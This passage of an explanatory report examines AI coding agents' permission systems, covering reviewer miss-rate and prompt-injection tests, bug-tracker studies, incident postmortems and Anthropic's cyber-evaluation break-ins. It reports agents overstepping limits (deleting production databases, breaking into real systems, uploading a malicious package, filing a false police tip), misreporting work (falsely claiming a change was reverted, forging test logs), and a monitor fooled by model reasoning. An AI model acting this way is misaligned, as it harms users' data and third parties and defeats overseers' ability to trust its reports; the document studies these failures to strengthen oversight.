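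On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure somewhat overstates the reviewer's performance, because Anthropic had worked on some of those attacks. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes would have cut it to just under 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

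This is progress since March, when Anthropic reported that rewording the reviewer's instructions did more harm than good. But Apollo designed its attacks to find failures, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses ordinary mistakes, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were or who paid for the pilot, but it worked with Apollo on the test and announced the results itself.

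Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review.

With permission checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about 2 times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. That left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. For Codex, Auto-review reduced the number of successful attempts from 137 to 42, a drop of about 70%. The test, which Anthropic paid for, therefore gives better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer works than that Anthropic's does.

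Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the current model and its reviewer. It also gave both products the same basic browser tools, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would mean the true success rate is very likely below about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are closely related. If only the scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%.

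Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for its users. Outside researchers have since reported failures of auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says Anthropic regards auto mode as a best-effort convenience and not a security guarantee.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's remaining comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm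 that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious unintended harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, an attempt that the reviewer blocked also triggered a flag. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to rule this out.

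Users also choose their mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck about switching out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure, where mistakes are most serious. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the work is riskier. Auto mode sessions can run much longer without stopping, which gives an agent more chances to do damage and biases the comparison in the other direction. Anthropic had good reason to look at real sessions, but this comparison is its weakest argument.

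### Why AmPermBench found an 81% miss rate

Anthropic carried out or arranged all of these tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently that April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling stale jobs on a computing cluster or deleting old files from cloud storage. The requests vary in how precisely they identify the target, how many things they might affect and whether the setting is low- or high-risk. One request is for Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where someone else has a job with the same ticket number.

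Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. By the benchmark's rules, 142 of them touched a target the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those.

| | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits it never saw | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's launch test on real work. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% when Ji and colleagues turned the permission checks off. The difference is about four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

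Harder tasks explain more of the gap between 17% and 81% than the unseen file edits do, but how much more depends on which is counted first. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the 91 actions it judged, so counting the tasks first attributes about 53 percentage points to them and 11 to the edits. If the reviewer had missed only 17% of those 91 actions, the 51 unseen edits would still have raised the overall miss rate to about 47%. Counting the edits first therefore attributes about 30 points to them and 34 to the tasks.

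The edits also depend on how the researchers built the test. Of the 51 edits, 49 occurred in the cloud storage tasks. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited a local file where the simulation listed them. In a real storage service, changing a local list would not normally delete anything. But some projects keep instructions for live systems in ordinary files, and a bad edit there can cause damage later.

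Anthropic deliberately exempts edits inside the project from review. The exemption was still in place in Claude Code version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used for its tests in October. However, Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves changes to certain protected locations unless the user has chosen to bypass permission checks.

The tasks are difficult mostly because the requests leave things out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), by a team that shares members with AmPermBench's, tested Claude Code, Codex and another agent on instructions that varied in clarity. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. When an instruction was unclear, the agents usually guessed what the user meant instead of stopping.

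A reviewer that sees only the same vague request also has to guess what is authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the benchmark in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 actions twice more. It missed 16 with the original requests and 2 when the requests included the rules.

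This partly excuses the 81%, since a reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. But Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In Anthropic's example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches. By that standard, the reviewer should block an action when the user's permission is unclear, even if it hasn't been given the exact rule.

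Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of unauthorised actions in November, compared with 70.3% in April, but the improvement is uncertain because the November figure comes from only 24 actions (95% confidence interval about 35% to 72%). The reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of those same actions on three occasions. The number of unauthorised actions the agent sent to its reviewer fell more clearly, from 91 in April to 24 in November. The two teams didn't count actions in exactly the same way, but the newer agent probably overstepped less often, which would help users even if the reviewer hadn't improved.

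Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model as Claude Code's reviewer, and misses fell from 10 to 1. But the stronger model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134, which the miss rate alone would not have shown.

### Was this a real review of the March decision?

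Anthropic measured the reviewer again before changing the default, rather than relying on a few months without a disaster. It had outside testers do part of the work and strengthened the product in response to their findings. In addition to the changes that followed Apollo's test, the reviewer now gets information on whether a project contains unsaved changes before it evaluates a command that might discard them. It is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks.

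But Anthropic didn't report a new result for the test that produced the original 17%. In August it reported miss rates of 11% on the testers' commands and 7% on Apollo's attacks. Neither figure replaces the 17%, because a clearly dangerous command inserted into a coding task is usually easier to recognise than an overeager action that the user seems to have permitted. The August article also doesn't address edits inside the project, which AmPermBench had drawn attention to in April.

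Anthropic also changed its standard of comparison. In March, it compared auto mode with skipping the checks. In August, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible question about a default, because most people who keep a default are not unusually careful. But nobody had measured careful users, so the comparison doesn't settle whether auto mode is a step backward for them, as Anthropic had conceded it arguably was.

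Those users can choose manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. Some customers do switch back to it, including the Gusto engineer. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro also switches back when Claude reviews colleagues' code, and checks each review before it goes out. But a careful new user, who would have gotten prompts under the old default, now has to know about Anthropic's advice and switch modes before starting risky work.

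Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make the change. It reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more code changes, and it says auto mode makes its newest models more practical for tasks that take hours. These reasons don't invalidate the tests, but they make it more important to set the passing mark in advance. Anthropic hasn't published which test results would have led it to keep manual approval as the default.

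### Other Claude apps and Enterprise customers

Anthropic has since extended the decision to people who don't write code. In September it merged Cowork with ordinary chat. Users of the combined product could choose automatic or manual approval for each conversation, and manual was the default, according to *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, ending the manual default after about six weeks.

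In the same announcement, Anthropic said its August data were specific to Claude Code. It had used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it offered no similar comparison for tasks such as sorting a mailbox or booking a trip. Yan's experiment is closer to those tasks, and its results partly support the change. A model that reviewed the 18 actions in advance did better than the people, flagging all seven unrequested actions, but it also flagged 3 of the 11 that the task required. However, this model wasn't auto mode, and Yan wrote its instructions. The participants who had its help still made the final decision on every flagged action, and they blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested ones.

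In August, Anthropic left auto mode off by default for enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, but planned to change this within about a month. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code. This applies on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and Anthropic's permission documentation no longer limits the default to particular plans. Administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode.

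For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default in their organisations, but its October announcement gave no date. A programmer could therefore start with an automated reviewer while a colleague at the same company starts with approval prompts in the Claude app.

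## Bug trackers and user forums

AI agent products sometimes fail to show an approval prompt, or ignore the user's answer to it. The experiments on approval prompts assume that neither happens. Users are often the first people outside the company to notice these failures, and they report them on a public bug tracker or the company's forum. A staff member's reply can show that the company knew about the problem and what it told users to do in the meantime.

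### Safety failures reported on GitHub

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 547 safety failures from GitHub, where many software makers keep a public list of reported problems, called issues. They started with 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, cutting the list to 789. The first author and two annotators read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical consequences.

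They sorted the remaining issues into 33 kinds of failure, and one issue could belong to several. They also recorded which kinds appeared in 185 research papers, 148 found by searching 22 leading venues and 37 by following citations.

| Kind of failure | Issues (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring a user's constraint or instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 0 |
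| Bypassing authorisation | 100 | 0 |
| Claiming work the agent had not done | 86 | 0 |
| Forging evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages | 1 | 6 |
| Reproducing copyrighted code | 1 | 10 |

Authorisation bypass, in which agents got past access limits or ran commands without the user's approval, is the category most directly related to oversight. Ignored constraints matter too, because an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may be the only limit a user has set. False claims also weaken oversight, because users have little reason to check a mistake that the agent has reported as fixed. In one issue, a developer had told Claude to add code without modifying existing code. According to the developer, Claude changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reversed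 the change.

The research papers mostly dealt with problems of older tools, which suggested code for a person to use. But the zeros in the table probably understate how much researchers had studied agents, because the search kept only papers mainly about code generation and stopped at the end of 2025. It could have excluded a general paper on agents' permissions, and AmPermBench and several other studies of permissions have appeared since.

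The collection also leaves out many faults in the approval prompts themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six agent frameworks because their trackers were dominated by interface bugs, such as a missing approval button, and similar problems. But interface bugs can be hard to tell apart from faults in the model's behavior. In one Claude Code issue, a developer building a filter to block offensive usernames reports answering "no" when Claude asked to change the code, but Claude changed it anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to overactive safety training, but a bug that recorded the "no" as a "yes" would have looked the same to the developer.

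A log of the permission decision could settle the matter, but public issues rarely include one. Reporters sometimes quote the agent's own account of its mistake instead, and Al Hasan and Biswas use several of these accounts to illustrate the causes of failures. They seem to be weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true. An agent's account can also be plainly wrong. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

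The numbers don't rank products either. Every issue the study cites as an example comes from Claude Code, which has a large user base and an active tracker.

### Session logs and Reddit posts

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used records of 20,574 real coding sessions rather than filed complaints. Some records came from chat histories that developers had published with their code, and the rest came from developers who had opted in to a logging tool. A model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass removed claims that the record didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

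The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes. This is about three violations for every ten sessions, though they were surely not spread evenly. Only some of the violations involved missing oversight. Some agents marked tasks as done without waiting for the approval the developer had asked for, while others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Violations occurred in a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (49%) than in code editors (32%), but the two groups also used different agents for different work.

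The two studies give very different impressions of how much damage agents do. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of their 547 issues, or 27%, as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in 11 of 16,118 episodes. In most of those, the agent had done more than the developer authorised, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

Much of the gap probably arises because people have more reason to report a lost database than an agent that ignored a naming rule. But the lower figure may also be too low, because Tang and colleagues could only see damage that came up in the conversation, and their model matched human severity ratings only 64% of the time. They also found that in 91% of cases where the outcome was visible, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. This is partly a result of their method, which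 counted an episode only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. It found 6,623 accounts of agents handling delegated work in ways the user didn't expect. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of these accounts, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%. Needless requests for permission made up 1.2%, so these users complained more than three times as often about agents that didn't ask as about agents that asked too much.

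Those percentages describe what people chose to post about. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no relation between how often a failure came up on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it. The users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. If they are right, public complaints will tend to leave out the failures a company most needs to know about.

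The studies' findings on whether agents are getting better at following instructions may be compatible, though they appear to conflict. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from about 31% to 21% of the Reddit accounts between January 2025 and June 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes in the session logs over much the same period. A share can rise while the problem becomes rarer, and Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of misalignment per user message was falling. Of the three studies, only theirs has data on how much use its cases came from, and even its sessions come from developers willing to make them public.

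### A Cursor agent that skipped the confirmation

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, takes bug reports on a public forum, where its staff reply to users. In *Multi-agent copy from worktree*, a user of version 2.4.27, built on 31 January 2026, reported that an agent copied its files into the main project without asking. The agent had been working in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, and copied the files when it couldn't run the tests there. The copy command was not on the user's list of commands that could run without approval, and the agent asked for approval when it tried the same command later.

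A staff member replied that this was "a known issue with worktrees" and that the agent could bypass the confirmation system. The workaround, which the staff member admitted was not ideal, was to watch which folder the agent was using and stop it if it started copying files into the main project. Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window* describes worktrees as a way to run isolated tasks in the background, and a user who has to watch the agent loses much of that benefit.

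According to the reply, the agent lost track of which worktree (copy of the project) it should be working in, and the confirmation step then failed to stop it. Cursor's later replies are about the first fault. By spring, staff said in *Worktree lost when model switches* that the company had rebuilt worktrees "from the ground up", but a user of version 3.0.16 then reported a similar problem. In *Worktree application not consistent*, about a mid-April build, staff explained that the software didn't force the agent to stay in its worktree and relied on the model to remember the folder. According to *Agent Windows*, they reproduced a related fault in version 3.2.16 and had no date for a fix.

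Since the original report, Cursor has announced built-in worktree support for its Agents Window, where staff reproduced the 3.2.16 fault. These replies don't make clear whether the company fixed the confirmation step. Keeping the agent in the right folder would make the problem rarer, but a confirmation system should stop an unapproved command in any folder.

### Approval buttons that did not appear

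In the other fault, reported in *Cannot see or approve agent requested commands requiring approval*, a user of version 2.6.22, built on 27 March, saw the message "Waiting for Approval…" but no button to approve anything. The user could refuse by typing a message, so the agent did nothing without permission, but it also couldn't do anything that needed permission. Staff called it a known issue across several versions and operating systems, suggested starting a new chat, and had no date for a fix.

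By then the symptom was almost three months old. *I am not able to approve command. Interface bug* concerns a build from 2 January. A staff member first suggested that the command was already running, but the user objected that this plainly contradicted the message. Staff later apologised and promised that version 2.4 would fix several timing errors that caused the fault.

Staff repeated that promise in *Waiting for approval bug*, but users there later reported the same symptom in version 2.4 and in a test build of 2.5. The promised fix may have resolved only one of several causes. In June, in *Git commit approval UI missing*, staff separated two cases with the same symptom because they involved different parts of the code. One affected commits, which save changes to a project's history, and the other browser tools.

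The workarounds that staff suggested are worrying because they gave users a reason to let a blocked agent act without approval. In January, staff suggested turning on a setting that skips manual approval. In *MCP Tool Stuck on "Waiting for Approval..." with no Approve option*, they recommended that users of version 2.4.22 run tools automatically in a sandbox, without prompts. In June, they told a user whose browser tools were stuck that only switching to an automatic mode reliably helped. They conceded that this removed approval of individual actions entirely and was "temporary, not a real fix". Some users may never have changed the setting back.

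Cursor kept releasing versions with the problem after its staff had acknowledged it. Staff disclosed it mainly in replies to people who had already run into it. They gave no reason for tolerating it, but often told users that a new report would help prioritise it.

### Complaints about too many prompts

Prompts can also appear too often. In December 2025, users of Cursor 2.1.46 found that the agent had started asking them to accept every edit. Staff called this a known bug, asked for examples and tried a temporary fix, according to *AI Agent keeps prompting me to accept every code edit*. Meanwhile, one user stopped the prompts by turning off External File Protection, one of Cursor's safeguards.

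In *"Always run" permission ignored for terminal commands*, users reported that Google Antigravity kept asking for permission to run commands after they had chosen "Always run". One user got tired of waiting and built an extension to handle the prompts. A user later reported that version 1.22.2 had fixed the fault, except for some browser prompts, and staff then declared it resolved. In *Auto approvement is broken*, another user complained about having to watch the screen for a confirmation button and said that Google's policies prohibited such extensions.

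These complaints are mostly reasonable, because a product that ignores a user's choice of "Always run" is broken. Google's fix removed only prompts that users had already opted out of.

Makers face more pressure to remove needless prompts than to add missing ones, because a needless prompt interrupts the user immediately, perhaps dozens of times a day, while a missing one may go unnoticed until the agent damages something. Prompts also affect sales. In *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, a user warned Google that "constant babysitting" put Antigravity at a disadvantage against Cursor, where the equivalent setting worked.

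There is also a safety argument for fewer prompts. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post on Cursor's website, Gomes and McPeak cite approval fatigue, as OpenAI did for its own reviewer. When commercial and safety arguments both favour fewer prompts, outsiders can't easily tell which one drove the decision.

Cursor then encouraged people who used a list of approved commands to switch to its automated reviewer, Auto-review, in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. A staff member said this was safer for most of them because they "simply click Run on every command". That may well be true, but the reply included no figures.

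Some users complained that Cursor was removing checks. The approval prompt had a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review", so a user who clicked "Run" to approve one command also changed how Cursor would treat later ones. In *Run mode not respected*, staff conceded that the prompt didn't make consent clear enough and passed the complaint on. They also said that Auto-review automatically approves only low-risk commands. Forum complaints can therefore also push a company towards stronger checks. None of these threads proves that complaints caused a company to remove a particular check.

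### What a closed issue can establish

None of the three studies reports how many permission issues in the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were fixed, how many were closed as duplicates or for inactivity, and how many are still open. The Cursor threads show that even a reliable count of closed issues would be a poor measure of how many risks somebody had reviewed.

The forum automatically closed the thread *Waiting for approval bug* 22 days after the last reply. Its final messages were from users who still couldn't approve anything. A list of related threads in Eugen_Konkov (2026), *No Approve dialog, though agent wait for the approval*, shows that the thread had 1,902 views and was last active on 12 February, so it probably closed in early March. Staff were still calling the missing buttons a known issue in the version built on 27 March. The closure means only that people had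 stopped posting, perhaps because they had found a workaround, moved to another thread or given up on Cursor.

Staff also gather duplicate reports of one symptom in a single place. *Missing approval buttons in Cursor IDE prevent command execution*, for example, contains two complaints about different versions. This helps engineers, and Al Hasan and Biswas reasonably removed duplicates to avoid counting one incident twice. But combining duplicates hides how many people reported the fault, and it can conceal a separate bug that looks the same, which is why Cursor's staff kept the commit and browser cases apart.

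A fix is better evidence that somebody paid attention, but it doesn't prove that anyone with authority had judged the risk acceptable while users waited. An engineer may have fixed the bug because it was easy to repair.

The label "known issue" is just as hard to interpret. In *CRITICAL*, a user reported that an agent had deleted a file without permission in version 2.6.19. Staff called this a known issue, but said it happened when the user had set the agent to run everything and File-Deletion Protection was off. The user may not have chosen to turn the protection off. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, another user of the same version described having it off as the default and asked whether the behaviour was intentional or a bug.

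Even when deletion protection is on, it covers deletions by the editor's own tools but not by shell commands, as staff explained in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*. A user had reported that limit in an earlier thread, *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*. Staff didn't say in their reply whether Cursor plans to extend the protection or has decided to accept the limit.

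Cursor may well have made such decisions in private. A staff member who reproduced the worktree fault told the user that the report had been logged internally. Cursor also asks people to email security vulnerabilities instead of posting them publicly. This is sensible because a public report could help an attacker, but it means the most serious faults are the least likely to appear on the forum.

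The user who complained in January about the missing button had made a much simpler request, that the developers mark the report "Scheduled for later" if they didn't have time to investigate. Users would have learned more about Cursor's decision even from that label than they did from "known issue".

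## Postmortems of agent failures

A postmortem is an organisation's account, written after a failure, of what happened, which safeguard was missing and what will change. It is supposed to explain why the company left a fault in place, which a closed bug report rarely does. Many software companies write postmortems without blaming individuals, so that staff will admit mistakes. But when an agent is involved, a company can still blame the model, the permissions someone gave it, the user or its own product design, and companies mostly repair whatever they have blamed.

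### A shared database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and publishes web apps from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying the agent in July 2025 when it deleted his production database, which held his app's live data. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not supposed to change anything.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demo, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

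At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent experimenting with an app could damage the app's live data. The code freeze gave no protection because it was only an instruction to the agent. Replit must have known how its databases were set up, but it may not have weighed the risk of giving an agent access to them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and blamed neither the user nor the model. Tom's Hardware reported that staff worked over the weekend and began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad also announced better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

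Anyone with a Replit account can test the company's main fix. By May 2026, Replit stated in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. According to the same page, the agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a table or column in the development database, Replit applies that change to production when the user publishes the app. Publishing therefore works somewhat like an approval prompt, and it protects the data only if the user checks the pending changes.

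### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud systems had a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro decided to delete the environment it was working on and recreate it. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but in this case the engineers could go ahead without it.

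Amazon publicly disputed this account. It said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

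Amazon has a point about the permissions, which allowed the deletion and determine the worst that an agent can do. Its comparison with other tools is less convincing, because the agent itself decided to delete the environment. An engineer could have deleted it by hand, but would have had to think of doing so first, and most tools don't propose it.

In line with its diagnosis, Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems, which restores the missing second approval. The procedure is internal, so outsiders can't check whether engineers follow it. The phrase "broader than expected" suggests that nobody had knowingly accepted this exposure.

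### A deleted database on Railway

Railway hosts apps and databases for other companies. In April 2026, a customer, lifeof_jer, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the customer's production database and all backups of the disk it was on. The agent did this in nine seconds with one request to Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to the service.

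According to the customer, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. The customer had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised it could also delete a database.

Several safeguards were missing. The token had far broader permissions than its purpose required, Railway's API deleted the data without requiring further confirmation, and the backups were deleted along with it. Railway knew that this could happen to backups, because its documentation said that wiping a disk also deletes its backups. A customer who hadn't read this would reasonably have expected a backup to survive.

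The customer blamed both Cursor and Railway, but this is one side's account, from someone who had created the token and had just lost a database. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the API had carried out a properly authenticated request. But Railway also recovered the data and changed the API to delay deletions, giving customers time to reverse them. A customer could test the delay by deleting a disposable database.

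The "confession" in the title is the agent's own list of the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, as was the explanation from Lemkin's agent that it had "panicked". But the list does suggest that the agent had the rules as text and that nothing else enforced them.

Replit removed the agent's access to live data, Amazon required peer review, and Railway made the damage reversible. None of these repairs depends on the agent behaving better. In the US military's order of preference for safety measures, the changes at Replit and Railway would rank above warnings and training. Amazon's peer review would be in the last tier, with other procedures and training.

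### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's summer 2026 incidents happened in tests, not in products customers were using, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The incidents are useful here because Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks.

Anthropic asked its models to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network and told them they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had given them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

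In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and so arguably had reasonable grounds for thinking the systems were part of the exercise. It listed checks that were missing on its own side and its testing partner's, including careful validation of internet access beforehand and real-time monitoring of the logs.

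On 9 September Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The new diagnosis came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, which suggests it had not simply been misled. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding conversation were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

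The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead attributes the incidents mainly to the supply of test environments, because the same partner had built all of them. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins. But isolating one environment doesn't correct the model's biased reasoning, which remains when the model is used in another. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

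Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July:

- Its new live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
- The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two.
- New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

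The last result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from auto mode's reviewer, although that reviewer would still have missed one incident.

The first search for such incidents was incomplete too. It covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The evidence mostly supports that objection, since a competitor's disclosure had prompted the first search.

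By 31 August Anthropic had admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also changed its advice on prompts, recommending that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

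In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately took a risk by giving Mythos 5 internet access during cyber tests. This was then its standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard.

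### A false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases, too, came from evaluations and internal use, not customers' products.

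The best-known case is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had the model invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in the tip form with the words "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip was marked as spam.

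Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted it, though police criticised the delay as two months.

The need for a check was fairly obvious from the assignment, because a model that makes up tasks on random live pages will sooner or later come across a form with real consequences. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting anything. It evidently knew the pages were live, though it may not have thought about police forms.

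Anthropic may also have been looking for incidents more serious than a false tip in its earlier searches. By 9 September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and reported no further case as severe as the break-ins. A false tip could easily be less severe than those and still waste a detective's time or distress a victim's family.

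In response to the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The August rules had made isolation the default only for cyber evaluations. But agents that browse the web eventually need testing on something like the real web, so Anthropic will probably have to decide when to restore access. Outsiders can't see whether the suspension is still in force.

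### Safeguards that failed silently

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes the incident, described earlier, in which an employee's unmonitored agents deleted jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic had accepted the general gap in its monitoring before the incident, but learned only afterwards that old instructions were switching off the permission checks.

Other lapses in the report involved safeguards that people wrongly assumed were working. For almost a year, traffic from contractors who rated the models' answers ran without filters for biological weapons because it was labelled "internal use". According to thezvi, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

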